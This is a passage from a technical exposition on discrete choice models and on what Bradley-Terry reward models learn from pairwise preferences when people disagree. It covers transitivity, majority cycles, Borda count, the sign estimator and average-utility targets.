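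*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an example from the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child still can't decide between this bicycle and the pony, but immediately picks it over the plain bicycle. Suppose the child would pick the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99 percent of the time, and the plain bicycle over the pony half the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that the child would pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony 99 percent of the time. In the correlated probit, the bicycles are close to each other and far from the pony, so the bell strongly affects the choice between the bicycles but barely affects the choice between a bicycle and the pony.

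### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$. Stochastic transitivity is a family of conditions on $p_{ik}$ that apply when $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half.

| Form | Requirement | If $p_{ij}=0.6$ and $p_{jk}=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | $p_{ik} \ge 1/2$ | $p_{ik}$ is at least 0.5 |
| Moderate | $p_{ik} \ge \min(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$ | $p_{ik}$ is at least 0.6 |
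| Strong | $p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$ | $p_{ik}$ is at least 0.8 |

(He and Natenzon use a slightly stricter moderate form, in which $p_{ik}$ must exceed the smaller probability unless all three are equal. No finite dataset could distinguish the two versions.)

Bradley-Terry satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are at least one half, then $s_i \ge s_j \ge s_k$. The gap $s_i - s_k$ is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Because the logistic function is increasing, $p_{ik}$ is at least as large as both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$. The same argument covers any model in which the probability is an increasing function of the score difference, including a probit whose distances are all equal. Bradley-Terry also determines $p_{ik}$ exactly from the other two probabilities, because odds multiply along the chain. For example, if $p_{ij}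 = 0.6$ and $p_{jk} = 0.8$, the odds are 1.5 and 4, so the odds of $i$ against $k$ are 6, a probability of about 0.86.

The correlated probit obeys the moderate form. He and Natenzon credit the central argument to Halff, who gave it in 1976 for a wider class of models. It starts from the identity

$$X_i - X_k = (X_i - X_j) + (X_j - X_k).$$

The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, because a correlation is never more than 1. Hence $d_{ik} \le d_{ij} + d_{jk}$, which is the triangle inequality. Now let $a = (\mu_i-\mu_j)/d_{ij}$ and $b = (\mu_j-\mu_k)/d_{jk}$, both non-negative, and let $m$ be the smaller of them. Then

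$$\mu_i - \mu_k = a\,d_{ij} + b\,d_{jk} \;\ge\; m\,(d_{ij}+d_{jk}) \;\ge\; m\,d_{ik}.$$

Dividing by $d_{ik}$ and applying $\Phi$ gives $p_{ik} \ge \Phi(m) = \min(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$.

He and Natenzon also prove a converse, that any pairwise probabilities satisfying the moderate form equal $F\big((u_i-u_j)/d_{ij}\big)$ for some utilities $u$, some distances that obey the triangle inequality and some increasing function $F$. The correlated probit also requires $F$ to be the normal curve and the distances to come from a covariance matrix. These restrictions exclude only borderline cases when there are three options, but they matter when there are more. For example, He and Natenzon construct probabilities for six options that satisfy the moderate form but that no random utility model can produce, because such a model would need three non-overlapping groups, each containing nearly half of the population.

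The moderate form still rules out a lot. If $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$ 95 percent of the time each, the moderate form requires $i$ to beat $k$ at least 95 percent of the time, while the weak form would allow only 51 percent. But the moderate form is too loose to support estimation by itself. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that as the number of options $n$ grows, the error of the best estimator shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ under the strong form but stays above a fixed constant under the moderate form.

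### Three options worked through

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ have mean utilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Let the distance between $A$ and $B$ be 0.1, like that between two drafts of one answer, and let $C$ be at a distance of 1 from each.

| Pair | Correlated probit | Bradley-Terry fitted to the first two pairs | Bradley-Terry fitted to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ over $B$ | 84% | 84% | 74% |
| $B$ over $C$ | 54% | 54% | 44% |
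| $A$ over $C$ | 58% | 86% | 68% |

The probit's probability for $A$ over $C$ is $\Phi(0.2)$, or 58 percent. This violates the strong form, which requires at least 84 percent, but satisfies the moderate form, which requires at least 54. Bradley-Terry multiplies odds of 5.3 and 1.17 to get 6.2, which predicts 86 percent. When it is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from all three pairs, it misses every probability. Its ranking then follows each option's average win rate, or Borda count, which places $C$ above $B$ even though most people prefer $B$ to $C$.

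These distances have two natural readings. $A$ and $B$ could be alike, with all three utilities having a variance of 0.5, a correlation of 0.99 between $A$ and $B$, and no correlation between either of them and $C$. Or $C$ could be divisive, with all three utilities independent and variances of 0.005 for $A$ and $B$ and 0.995 for $C$. Both readings give the differences between utilities the same joint distribution, so they are the same model and no choice data could distinguish them.

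Real choices can look much like the example. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, takes up an experiment in which KitKat beat M&M's in 84 percent of choices, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58 percent, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in 61 percent. From the first two figures Bradley-Terry would predict 88 percent for the last pair. A probit that matches all three must put KitKat and M&M's very close together, at between 6 and 10 percent of the distance from KitKat to Fruit Snacks. Si shows that a population with fixed rankings could also produce the figures:

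- 58 percent rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks.
- 23 percent rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16 percent rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3 percent rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's.

He and Natenzon collect several violations of the strong form, including one from biology. Female túngara frogs chose one male's call over a second in 63 percent of trials and the second over a third in 84 percent. They chose the first over the third in only 69 percent, whereas Bradley-Terry would predict 90 percent from the other two rates.

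### Majorities and averages

In the probit's pairwise formula, $p_{ij} > 1/2$ exactly when $\mu_i > \mu_j$. Majorities therefore rank the options in the order of their means, so a majority cycle is impossible.

Real populations can have such cycles. Suppose a third of people rank $A$ over $B$ over $C$, a third rank $B$ over $C$ over $A$, and a third rank $C$ over $A$ over $B$. Then two thirds prefer $A$ to $B$, two thirds prefer $B$ to $C$, and two thirds prefer $C$ to $A$. Bradley-Terry fitted to these choices makes every pair a tie. The correlated probit can do slightly better by putting two of the options very close together and the third far away, which matches one pair and leaves the other two as near-ties. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that a reward model can reproduce the majority's preferences if and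 only if they contain no cycle.

There is a limit to how strong a cycle can be in a population of consistent people. Each person must agree with at least one, and at most two, of the statements "$A$ over $B$", "$B$ over $C$" and "$C$ over $A$". Averaging over the population gives

$$1 \le p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2,$$

and the cycle above reaches the upper limit. As Si points out, the inequality also excludes some patterns without cycles. If $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$ 90 percent of the time, $A$ can't beat $C$ only 60 percent of the time, because at least 80 percent of people must hold both preferences. The correlated probit would require at least 90.

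Some alignment researchers therefore stop giving each answer a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on a general preference model, which scores each pair of answers directly and can represent cycles. But a model that scores pairs without restriction could also assign a probability of 90 percent to each of the three preferences in a cycle, which no population of consistent people could produce.

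Because the normal curve is symmetric, the probit also cannot represent a case where the majority prefers one option but average utility favours the other. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer $i$ to $j$ by 1 unit of utility, and 40 percent prefer $j$ to $i$ by 3 units. The majority favours $i$, but the average difference is 0.6 in favour of $j$. A probit that matches the 60 percent must give $i$ the higher mean, because the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal. Bradley-Terry has the same limitation, since the logistic curve is also symmetric. How much this matters depends on whether strength of feeling can be compared between people at all. One cannot infer the scale of a person's utilities from their choices, so evidence of an intense minority would have to come from other sources, such as ratings or what people are willing to give up.

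Normal distributions also extend without limit in both directions. Train's (2009) textbook chapter on the model, *Probit*, uses price as an example. If people's responses to a higher price are normally distributed, some of them must prefer to pay more. With a mean response of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, 2.3 percent of buyers would prefer the higher price.

### Separate camps and decoys

A correlated probit can match how often two choices by the same person agree and still misdescribe how a population is divided. Suppose half of the population picks the blunt answer to any request with probability 90 percent, and the other half with probability 10 percent. Two choices by the same person then agree 82 percent of the time. The probit reproduces this if the difference in utility between the blunt and gentle answers has a correlation of 0.84 from one request to another. Over ten requests,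 however, it predicts too many undecided people and too many extreme ones. It predicts that 4 percent of people will pick five blunt answers and five gentle ones, when only 0.15 percent do, and that 52 percent will pick the same kind of answer all ten times, when only 35 percent do.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each camp, with an allowance for random answers. The paper applies this mixture mainly to repeated choices by language models, but also to human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. Fitting the human answers took about 2.6 components, in a count that gives less weight to small ones. This doesn't prove that people fall into two or three camps, because a mixture may also need several components to approximate one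 broad spread of opinion.

One of Chawla and colleagues' findings does count against the correlated probit, at least as a model of a machine's choices. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A correlated probit can't produce this cycle, though it can violate strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models obey strong transitivity, but they mean only models with independent, identically distributed noise.

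No random utility model can express the decoy effect. Suppose a shop sells a cheap, plain camera and an expensive, good one, then adds a third that costs as much as the good one but is worse. The third camera is a decoy if it makes more people buy the good one. In a random utility model, anyone who ranks the good camera first among the three also ranks it above the cheap one, so adding the third can't raise the good camera's share. He and Natenzon consider this property, called regularity, reasonable for a population of consistent consumers. They are less sure that it holds for one person's variable choices, and cite a 1982 study of decoys by Huber, Payne and Puto.

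### Nested logit

Nested logit relaxes IIA by sorting the options into groups, or nests, whose members have correlated utilities. Each nest $k$ has a parameter $\lambda_k$, above 0 and at most 1, which is smaller when its members are more alike. The probability of choosing some option in nest $k$ is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_{j \in k} e^{s_j/\lambda_k}\Big)^{\lambda_k},$$

and within the nest the probability of choosing $i$ is proportional to $e^{s_i/\lambda_k}$. If every $\lambda_k$ is 1, this is the ordinary logit. For a car and a nest of two buses, all with equal scores, the car's share is $1/(1+2^{\lambda})$. It rises from a third at $\lambda = 1$ to 41 percent at $\lambda = 0.5$, and approaches one half as $\lambda$ approaches 0.

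IIA still holds within each nest. The odds between two options in different nests depend on every option in those two nests and on no others. *Generalized Extreme Value Models*, a set of lecture slides, calls this property independence of irrelevant nests.

He and Natenzon show that, for a choice between two options, the nested logit formula becomes $\sigma\big((s_i - s_j)/d_{ij}\big)$, where the distance $d_{ij}$ is $\lambda_k$ if both options are in nest $k$ and 1 if they are in different nests. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so nested logit, like the probit, obeys moderate transitivity and excludes majority cycles. It also handles the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, giving a 58 percent chance of choosing $A$ over $C$ when $A$ and $B$ share a nest with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the scores match the first two pairs.

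This takes only one extra parameter for each nest with two or more members, but someone has to choose the nests, and each option can belong to only one. Answers that differ in both tone and length could be grouped by tone or by length, but not by both. The model also can't represent a compromise equally close to two opposed options, because a compromise that shares a nest with one of them is as far from the other as the two opposites are from each other.

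### Mixed logit and the approximation theorem

The two camps that each obey IIA are a simple mixed logit. In general, people's score vectors $s$ can have any distribution $G$, and

$$P(i \mid R) = \int \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in R} e^{s_j}}\,dG(s).$$

When $G$ has a finite number of possible values, each value describes a camp, or latent class. Three classes are enough to produce a majority cycle. If each third of the population in the cycle above follows a logit with scores of 2, 0 and −2 for its first, second and third choices, each majority in the cycle is 59 percent. Wider gaps between the scores bring the majorities closer to two thirds. Mixed logit can also represent an intense minority and sharply separate camps.

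*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) proved that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of practically any random utility model arbitrarily closely. The theorem assumes that the options' attributes and people's characteristics lie in bounded, closed ranges, that utility is a continuous function of them, that choice sets have a maximum size and that ties have zero probability. The proof approximates utility by a polynomial and then adds a small amount of Gumbel noise.

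For a fixed list of options the main idea takes only a few lines. Draw a person's utilities $X$ from the model to be approximated, multiply them by a large number $c$, and use the results as that person's logit scores. The person then chooses $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{cX_i}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{cX_j}}.$$

As $c$ grows, this approaches 1 for the option with the highest utility and 0 for the others. Averaging over the population therefore gives the original model's choice probabilities in the limit.

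This construction can imitate a correlated probit, but the Gumbel noise must be small compared with the shortest distance between options. In the example, $A$ and $B$ are only 0.1 apart, and the probit gives $A$ an 84 percent chance of beating $B$. The mixed logit gives 70 percent with $c = 10$ and reaches 84 percent when $c$ is around 100.

McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem gives no practical guide to how many terms a good approximation needs. Even if a suitable mixed logit exists, it may not be identifiable from the data, and computing its probabilities usually requires simulation.

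Researchers often make each person's scores a linear function of a few recorded features, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a model is flexible enough. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2026) shows that, for a fixed set of $n$ options, such a model can approximate every random utility model across choice sets if and only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent. In general, this requires at least $n-1$ features.

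For example, suppose the only feature is length, and three answers differ in length. Each person's score for an answer is their personal taste for length times the answer's length, plus a constant for that answer that everyone shares. The medium answer's length is a weighted average of the other two lengths, so its score differs from the same weighted average of their scores by the same amount for everyone. If that amount is positive, nobody scores the medium answer lowest, and if it is negative, nobody scores it highest. Apart from random noise, the model therefore can't describe a population in which some people like the medium answer best and others like it least.

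Chang and colleagues applied their result to sales of four DVDs with two recorded features, one fewer than the condition requires. The linear mixed logit could not closely approximate 12 of the 24 possible rankings. It also ruled out substantial substitution between certain pairs of DVDs, so a shop relying on it could drop the wrong title.

The table gives the number of free parameters for ten options when every option has its own score.

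| Model | Free parameters | Majority cycles | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9 | No | Independent Gumbel utilities |
| Nested logit with three nests | 12 | No | Which options belong together |
| Mixed logit with three classes | 29 | Yes | The number of classes |
| Correlated probit | 53 | No | Jointly normal utilities |
| Mixed logit with jointly normal scores | 54 | No | Jointly normal scores plus Gumbel noise |

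A mixed logit is only as flexible as its distribution of scores. If the scores are jointly normal, the difference between two utilities is a normal variable plus a logistic one. Both are symmetric, so the majority again prefers the option with the higher average utility, and cycles are impossible. With a few latent classes, the model can represent cycles, and for large numbers of options it needs far fewer parameters than the probit. With five classes and a hundred options, it has 499 parameters, while the probit has 5,048. But everyone in a class has the same scores, so the model can't represent differences in taste within a class.

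## Proofs about what a Bradley-Terry reward means when people disagree

Developers who fit Bradley-Terry to a population with mixed tastes get one score per answer, even if no set of scores could reproduce the population's choices. With enough data, these scores rank the answers by their average win rate, also called the Borda count. The examples in earlier sections used this fact without proof.

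### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the result for data with hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The main example is the identity of the person choosing. Another is the instructions annotators receive. If some are told to look for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, their choices conflict because of a difference that is missing from the reward model's inputs.

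The theorem assumes a finite list of options, unlimited data, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each option that the fit can set freely. It assumes nothing about how the choice probabilities $p_{ij}$ arise. For one pair, the average training penalty is

$$-p_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)-p_{ji}\log\sigma(s_j-s_i),$$

and its derivative with respect to $s_i$ is $\sigma(s_i-s_j)-p_{ij}$, the predicted probability minus the true one. At the minimum, the derivatives for all of option $i$'s rivals must sum to zero, so the fitted scores $\hat s$ satisfy

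$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(\hat s_i-\hat s_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}.$$

The fit therefore matches every option's average win rate exactly, even if it gets every pair wrong. Since $\sigma(\hat s_i-\hat s_i)=\tfrac12$, adding one half to both sides turns the left side into $f(\hat s_i)$, where $f(t)=\sum_j\sigma(t-\hat s_j)$. The function $f$ is increasing and is the same for every option, so an option with a higher score has a higher sum on the right, and therefore a higher Borda count.

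*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar proof and traces the equation for the win rates to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Its version allows some options to appear more often than others, in which case an option's Borda count is its probability of beating a rival drawn at random from the data. The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum. There is no minimum if one option always wins, because its score grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on large scores that leaves the ranking unchanged.

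The scores in a real reward model are not free, because one network computes all of them with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues showing that when the reward is a linear function of fixed features, the fit can score one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first. This can't happen with free scores, because the fit then ranks answers by Borda count, and an answer that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda count.

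Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each, provided that some people are close to indifferent. In the correlated probit, the two rankings agree whenever all the distances $d_{ij}$ are equal.

### A divisive option that wins every majority

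When the distances are unequal, Bradley-Terry can put the wrong option first. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The distance between $B$ and $C$ is 0.5, and $A$ is at a distance of 10 from both. The middle column shows the normal CDF of each difference in means divided by the corresponding distance.

| Pair | Correlated probit | Bradley-Terry fitted to all three pairs |
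|---|---|---|
| $A$ over $B$ | 52% | 41% |
| $A$ over $C$ | 54% | 65% |
| $B$ over $C$ | 84% | 73% |

$A$ has the highest mean, beats both $B$ and $C$ by majority, and is the first choice of 52 percent of people among the three options. But its Borda count, the average of its win rates against the other two, is 0.53 (from 0.52 and 0.54), while $B$'s is 0.66 (from 0.48 and 0.84). The fitted scores are 0.99 for $B$, 0.62 for $A$ and 0 for $C$. If a language model was equally likely to answer with $A$ or $B$ before training, training it on these scores with $\tau = 0.1$ makes $B$ about 40 times as likely as $A$.

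$B$ leads because of $C$. If we replace $C$ with a slightly worse version of $A$, with a mean of 0.5, at a distance of 0.5 from $A$ and 10 from $B$, then $A$'s Borda count rises to 0.68 and $B$'s falls to 0.49, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Even with the original three options, the ranking depends on how often each one appears. If $C$ makes up less than about 6 percent of the sampled answers, $A$ comes first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case with two types of user, where raising one answer's share of the samples from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited amount.

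The effect does not depend on normal distributions. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 percent of people value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value the second option at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values the third at 2. The first option has by far the highest average value, and 60 percent of people prefer it to each of the others. But the second has the higher Borda count, because 90 percent prefer it to the third.

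### Error or compromise

If the score is meant to estimate average utility, putting $B$ first is an error. Halpern and colleagues say the case for Borda count as a voting rule is that it rewards broadly acceptable answers and marks down polarising ones, so it tends to choose an answer that no group strongly objects to. They also report the standard criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

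Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an option's Borda count is its average position in people's rankings, on a scale from 0 for last place to 1 for first. This gives another argument for Borda count, because everyone uses the same scale. People with stronger feelings don't get more influence, and nobody has to compare how strongly different people feel. However, an option's position depends on which other options are in the list.

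These arguments give little support for choosing $B$ in the example. The 52 percent who prefer $A$ to $B$ do so by 8.2 units of utility on average, and the 48 percent who prefer $B$ do so by 7.8. Most of $A$'s supporters rank $B$ second only because $C$ is slightly worse, and a ranking treats that small step as equal to the large one from $A$ to $B$. Borda count also does not favour an option merely for being a compromise in a correlated probit population. If two opposed options each have a mean of 0.1, and a compromise at a distance of 1 from each has a mean of 0, the compromise has a Borda count of 0.46 and the other two have 0.52.

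As with the earlier three-option example, we can't tell from people's choices which option they disagree about. They might disagree about $A$, or they might all value $A$ at 1 and disagree about $B$ and $C$ together. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some people hate would choose $B$ in the first case and $A$ in the second, but Bradley-Terry ranks $B$ first in both.

Shirali and colleagues call one form of the problem "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. People prefer a medium summary to each of the others only 50.3 percent of the time. Unlike in the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, the majority preference here disagrees with the average reward.

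A developer who does want to mark down divisive answers can do so explicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of utilities instead of a single number. One version gives each answer a mean and a variance, which makes it a probit with independent utilities. The training data mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. On 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 percent of the time. Judging answers by the low end of their distributions reduced this to 20 percent with means and variances, and to 13 percent with a more flexible distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell from about 68 to 66 percent.

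### The case for a single score

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put any two answers in the same order as the true reward does, a property they call order consistency. Applying an increasing function to the scores would change the predicted probabilities but not which answer scores highest. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one therefore doesn't need accurate probabilities. In their view, Bradley-Terry is one acceptable method among several. They propose another, an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison without using the other answer as input.

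They assume that there is one true reward, and that annotators are more likely to pick the better answer when the gap in true reward is larger. Bradley-Terry and the probit with equal distances satisfy this, but the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$ does not if the true reward is average utility. $A$ and $B$ differ by 0.5, as do $B$ and $C$, yet people choose the better option 52 percent of the time in one case and 84 percent in the other. The classifier doesn't solve the problem either. It also puts $B$ first, because an answer's probability of beating a random rival is its Borda count.

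A correct ranking is also not enough for some kinds of training. In the usual procedure, the trained model's probability for an answer depends on $e^{r/\tau}$, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving $\tau$, but stretching some gaps more than others changes the probabilities in a way that changing $\tau$ cannot reproduce.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what the fit provides when Bradley-Terry is wrong. They show that the training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

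$$\mathbb{E}_{\{i,j\}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\big\|\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often people compare them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model's probability predicts a choice than the true one would. The fit therefore gives the best predictions, by this measure, that any single set of scores could give for pairs like those in the data.

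Pukdee and colleagues checked this with a small neural network on artificial data with 16 items. They altered the choice probabilities so that no set of scores could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did with the unaltered data. The average error in the choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas with the unaltered data it fell from 6.9 to 2.8.

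This is a good reason to keep Bradley-Terry for predicting choices, but the scores that predict best can still give the wrong ranking. In the example, the best-fitting scores reverse a 52 percent majority because doing so adds little to the loss and brings the prediction for $B$ over $C$ closer to 84 percent.

The same paper shows that Bradley-Terry is exactly right if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers in a record are statistically independent, as they would be if a developer generated good answers with one process and bad answers with another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how common it is among winners relative to losers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition fails if someone produces the good answer by editing the bad one.

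### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep the single score but replace the loss. In place of the logarithmic penalty they count how many recorded choices the scores put in the wrong order, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sign}}(r)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_t,y_t^w)<r(x_t,y_t^l)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Every mistake counts equally, however far apart the scores are, so the best ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, unless the majorities form a cycle. The ranking $A$, $B$, $C$ misorders 36.6 percent of choices and the ranking $B$, $A$, $C$ misorders 38.0 percent, so the sign estimator puts $A$ first.

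The result matches average utility if people's disagreement is symmetric. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the amount by which a person's utility for option $i$ differs from the population's average. Aouad and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ have the same distribution, and that each person also makes logistic errors when choosing. If option $i$'s average utility exceeds option $j$'s by $t$, the probability that a random person chooses $i$ is

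$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(t+\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)\big].$$

By symmetry $g(0)$ is one half, and $g$ is increasing, so the majority always chooses the option with the higher average utility. Scores that minimise the loss therefore rank the options by average utility, for almost every pair the data cover.

The paper states the symmetry condition for each option separately, but the proof uses it for the difference $\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j$, which is a stronger requirement. For example, suppose that everyone in the earlier population with a majority cycle values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0 and −1. Each option's utility is then symmetric around 0 and all three averages are equal, but two thirds of people prefer $A$ to $B$.

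The correlated probit meets the full condition. Since its majorities follow the order of the means, ranking options by average utility doesn't require an estimate of $\Sigma$ or a record of who made each choice. But $\Sigma$ is needed to find the sizes of the gaps between means. The probit formula gives $\mu_i-\mu_j=d_{ij}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{ij})$, so a 52 percent majority could reflect a gap of 0.5 at a distance of 10 or a gap of 0.05 at a distance of 1.

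If average utility is a linear function of known features and the compared pairs differ in enough directions, the sign estimator recovers the feature weights up to a common scale, and therefore the relative sizes of the gaps in average utility. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Without features, the method has to estimate each narrow majority separately. A developer would need about 1,700 comparisons of $A$ and $B$ to have a 95 percent chance that the sample majority favours $A$.

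The loss is also hard to minimise, because it stays flat until two scores swap order and then jumps. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve that they steepen during training. Using the logistic loss, the obvious smooth substitute, would bring back Bradley-Terry.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each one, using a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and gave the probability that this person would prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. The standard fit disagreed with the average utilities about 12 percent of the time, and the sign estimator about 8 percent. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. The simulation did not impose symmetry on these people, which suggests that the estimator tolerates some departure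 from it. But the utilities came from a linear fit to one language model's imitations, so the test provides little evidence about how symmetric real disagreement is. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback.

Developers sometimes get a similar result without changing the loss, by having several people judge each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's voting rule. In a correlated probit population, this ranking again matches the order of the means.

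Neither method helps an intense minority like the one described earlier. Aouad and colleagues give a two-option example in which Bradley-Terry picks the option with the lower average utility. The sign estimator does no better, because Borda count and majority rule pick the same winner when there are two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on the users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

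### Average utility as the target for one model

Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer should maximise when one language model has to serve everyone. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function. A rule for combining these rewards must give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. They prove that only weighted sums, possibly with a constant added, meet this requirement. Weighting each person equally then gives the average reward.

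An example from Halpern and colleagues helps show why other rules fail. One answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, so the averages are equal. A rule based on the worst-off person's utility ranks the first answer higher, 2 to 1, and so does a rule that multiplies the two groups' utilities, 4 to 3. Adding 5 to the second group's utilities for both answers changes nobody's choices, but the first answer then gives the two groups 2 and 7, and the second gives them 3 and 6. Both rules now rank the second answer higher, although the averages are still equal.

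In general, one cannot tell from anonymous pairwise data which answer has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations choosing between $a$ and $b$. In the first, half the people prefer $b$ by 3 units and half prefer $a$ by 1. In the second, half prefer $b$ by 1 and half prefer $a$ by 3. If people always choose what they prefer, half of each population chooses $a$ and half chooses $b$, although $b$ has the higher average in the first and $a$ in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any continuous model of how each type of person chooses.

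This result does not apply to the sign estimator because of the estimator's assumptions. Symmetry alone is not enough to avoid the result, since both populations in the proof are symmetric around their averages. Some people must also be near indifference, so that their choices change when the average shifts slightly. Logistic errors guarantee this for the sign estimator, and the normal distribution guarantees it for the correlated probit.

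Without such assumptions, the developer has to learn something about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues start from an approximation. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in reward between two answers and $V$ is its variance across people, then

$$p \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative when $\bar\Delta$ is positive, so disagreement pulls the probability towards one half. The standard fit leaves out $V$, so disagreement makes its estimate of the difference in reward too close to zero. Shirali and colleagues estimate $V$ from pairs of choices by the same person and use it to correct the direct preference optimisation loss. The correction removes only part of the error, because the approximation leaves out further terms.

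Reaching the exact target takes much more. If every type judges every pair, Shirali and colleagues give a loss for direct training that leads to the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still be correct. To use all the data, a developer would have to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

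Halpern and colleagues also report a limit on what any method can achieve with anonymous data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by a Bradley-Terry model in which $\eta$ multiplies the reward differences, so people make fewer errors when $\eta$ is larger. If each annotator makes one comparison and $\eta$ is large, no method can guarantee more than about $2/\eta$ of the best achievable average reward, and choosing the Borda winner guarantees at most about $1/\eta$.

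### Comparing one person's utility with another's

An average of utilities means something only if a unit of utility is worth the same to different people. Choices can't establish this, because they don't reveal the scale of anyone's utilities. In the example with $A$ and $B$, suppose we halve the utilities of everyone who prefers $A$. Every choice stays the same, but the average difference goes from 0.5 in favour of $A$ to 1.6 in favour of $B$.

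Each model makes the comparison by assuming a form for the utilities. Shirali and colleagues give every type the same logistic curve, so a reward difference of 1 always means a 73 percent chance of choosing the better answer. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly therefore counts as having weak preferences. The correlated probit, as usually interpreted, has no such errors, and the comparison depends instead on the assumption that utilities are normally distributed. After the halving, the differences between $A$ and $B$ no longer follow a normal curve, so the model rules out that population by assumption.

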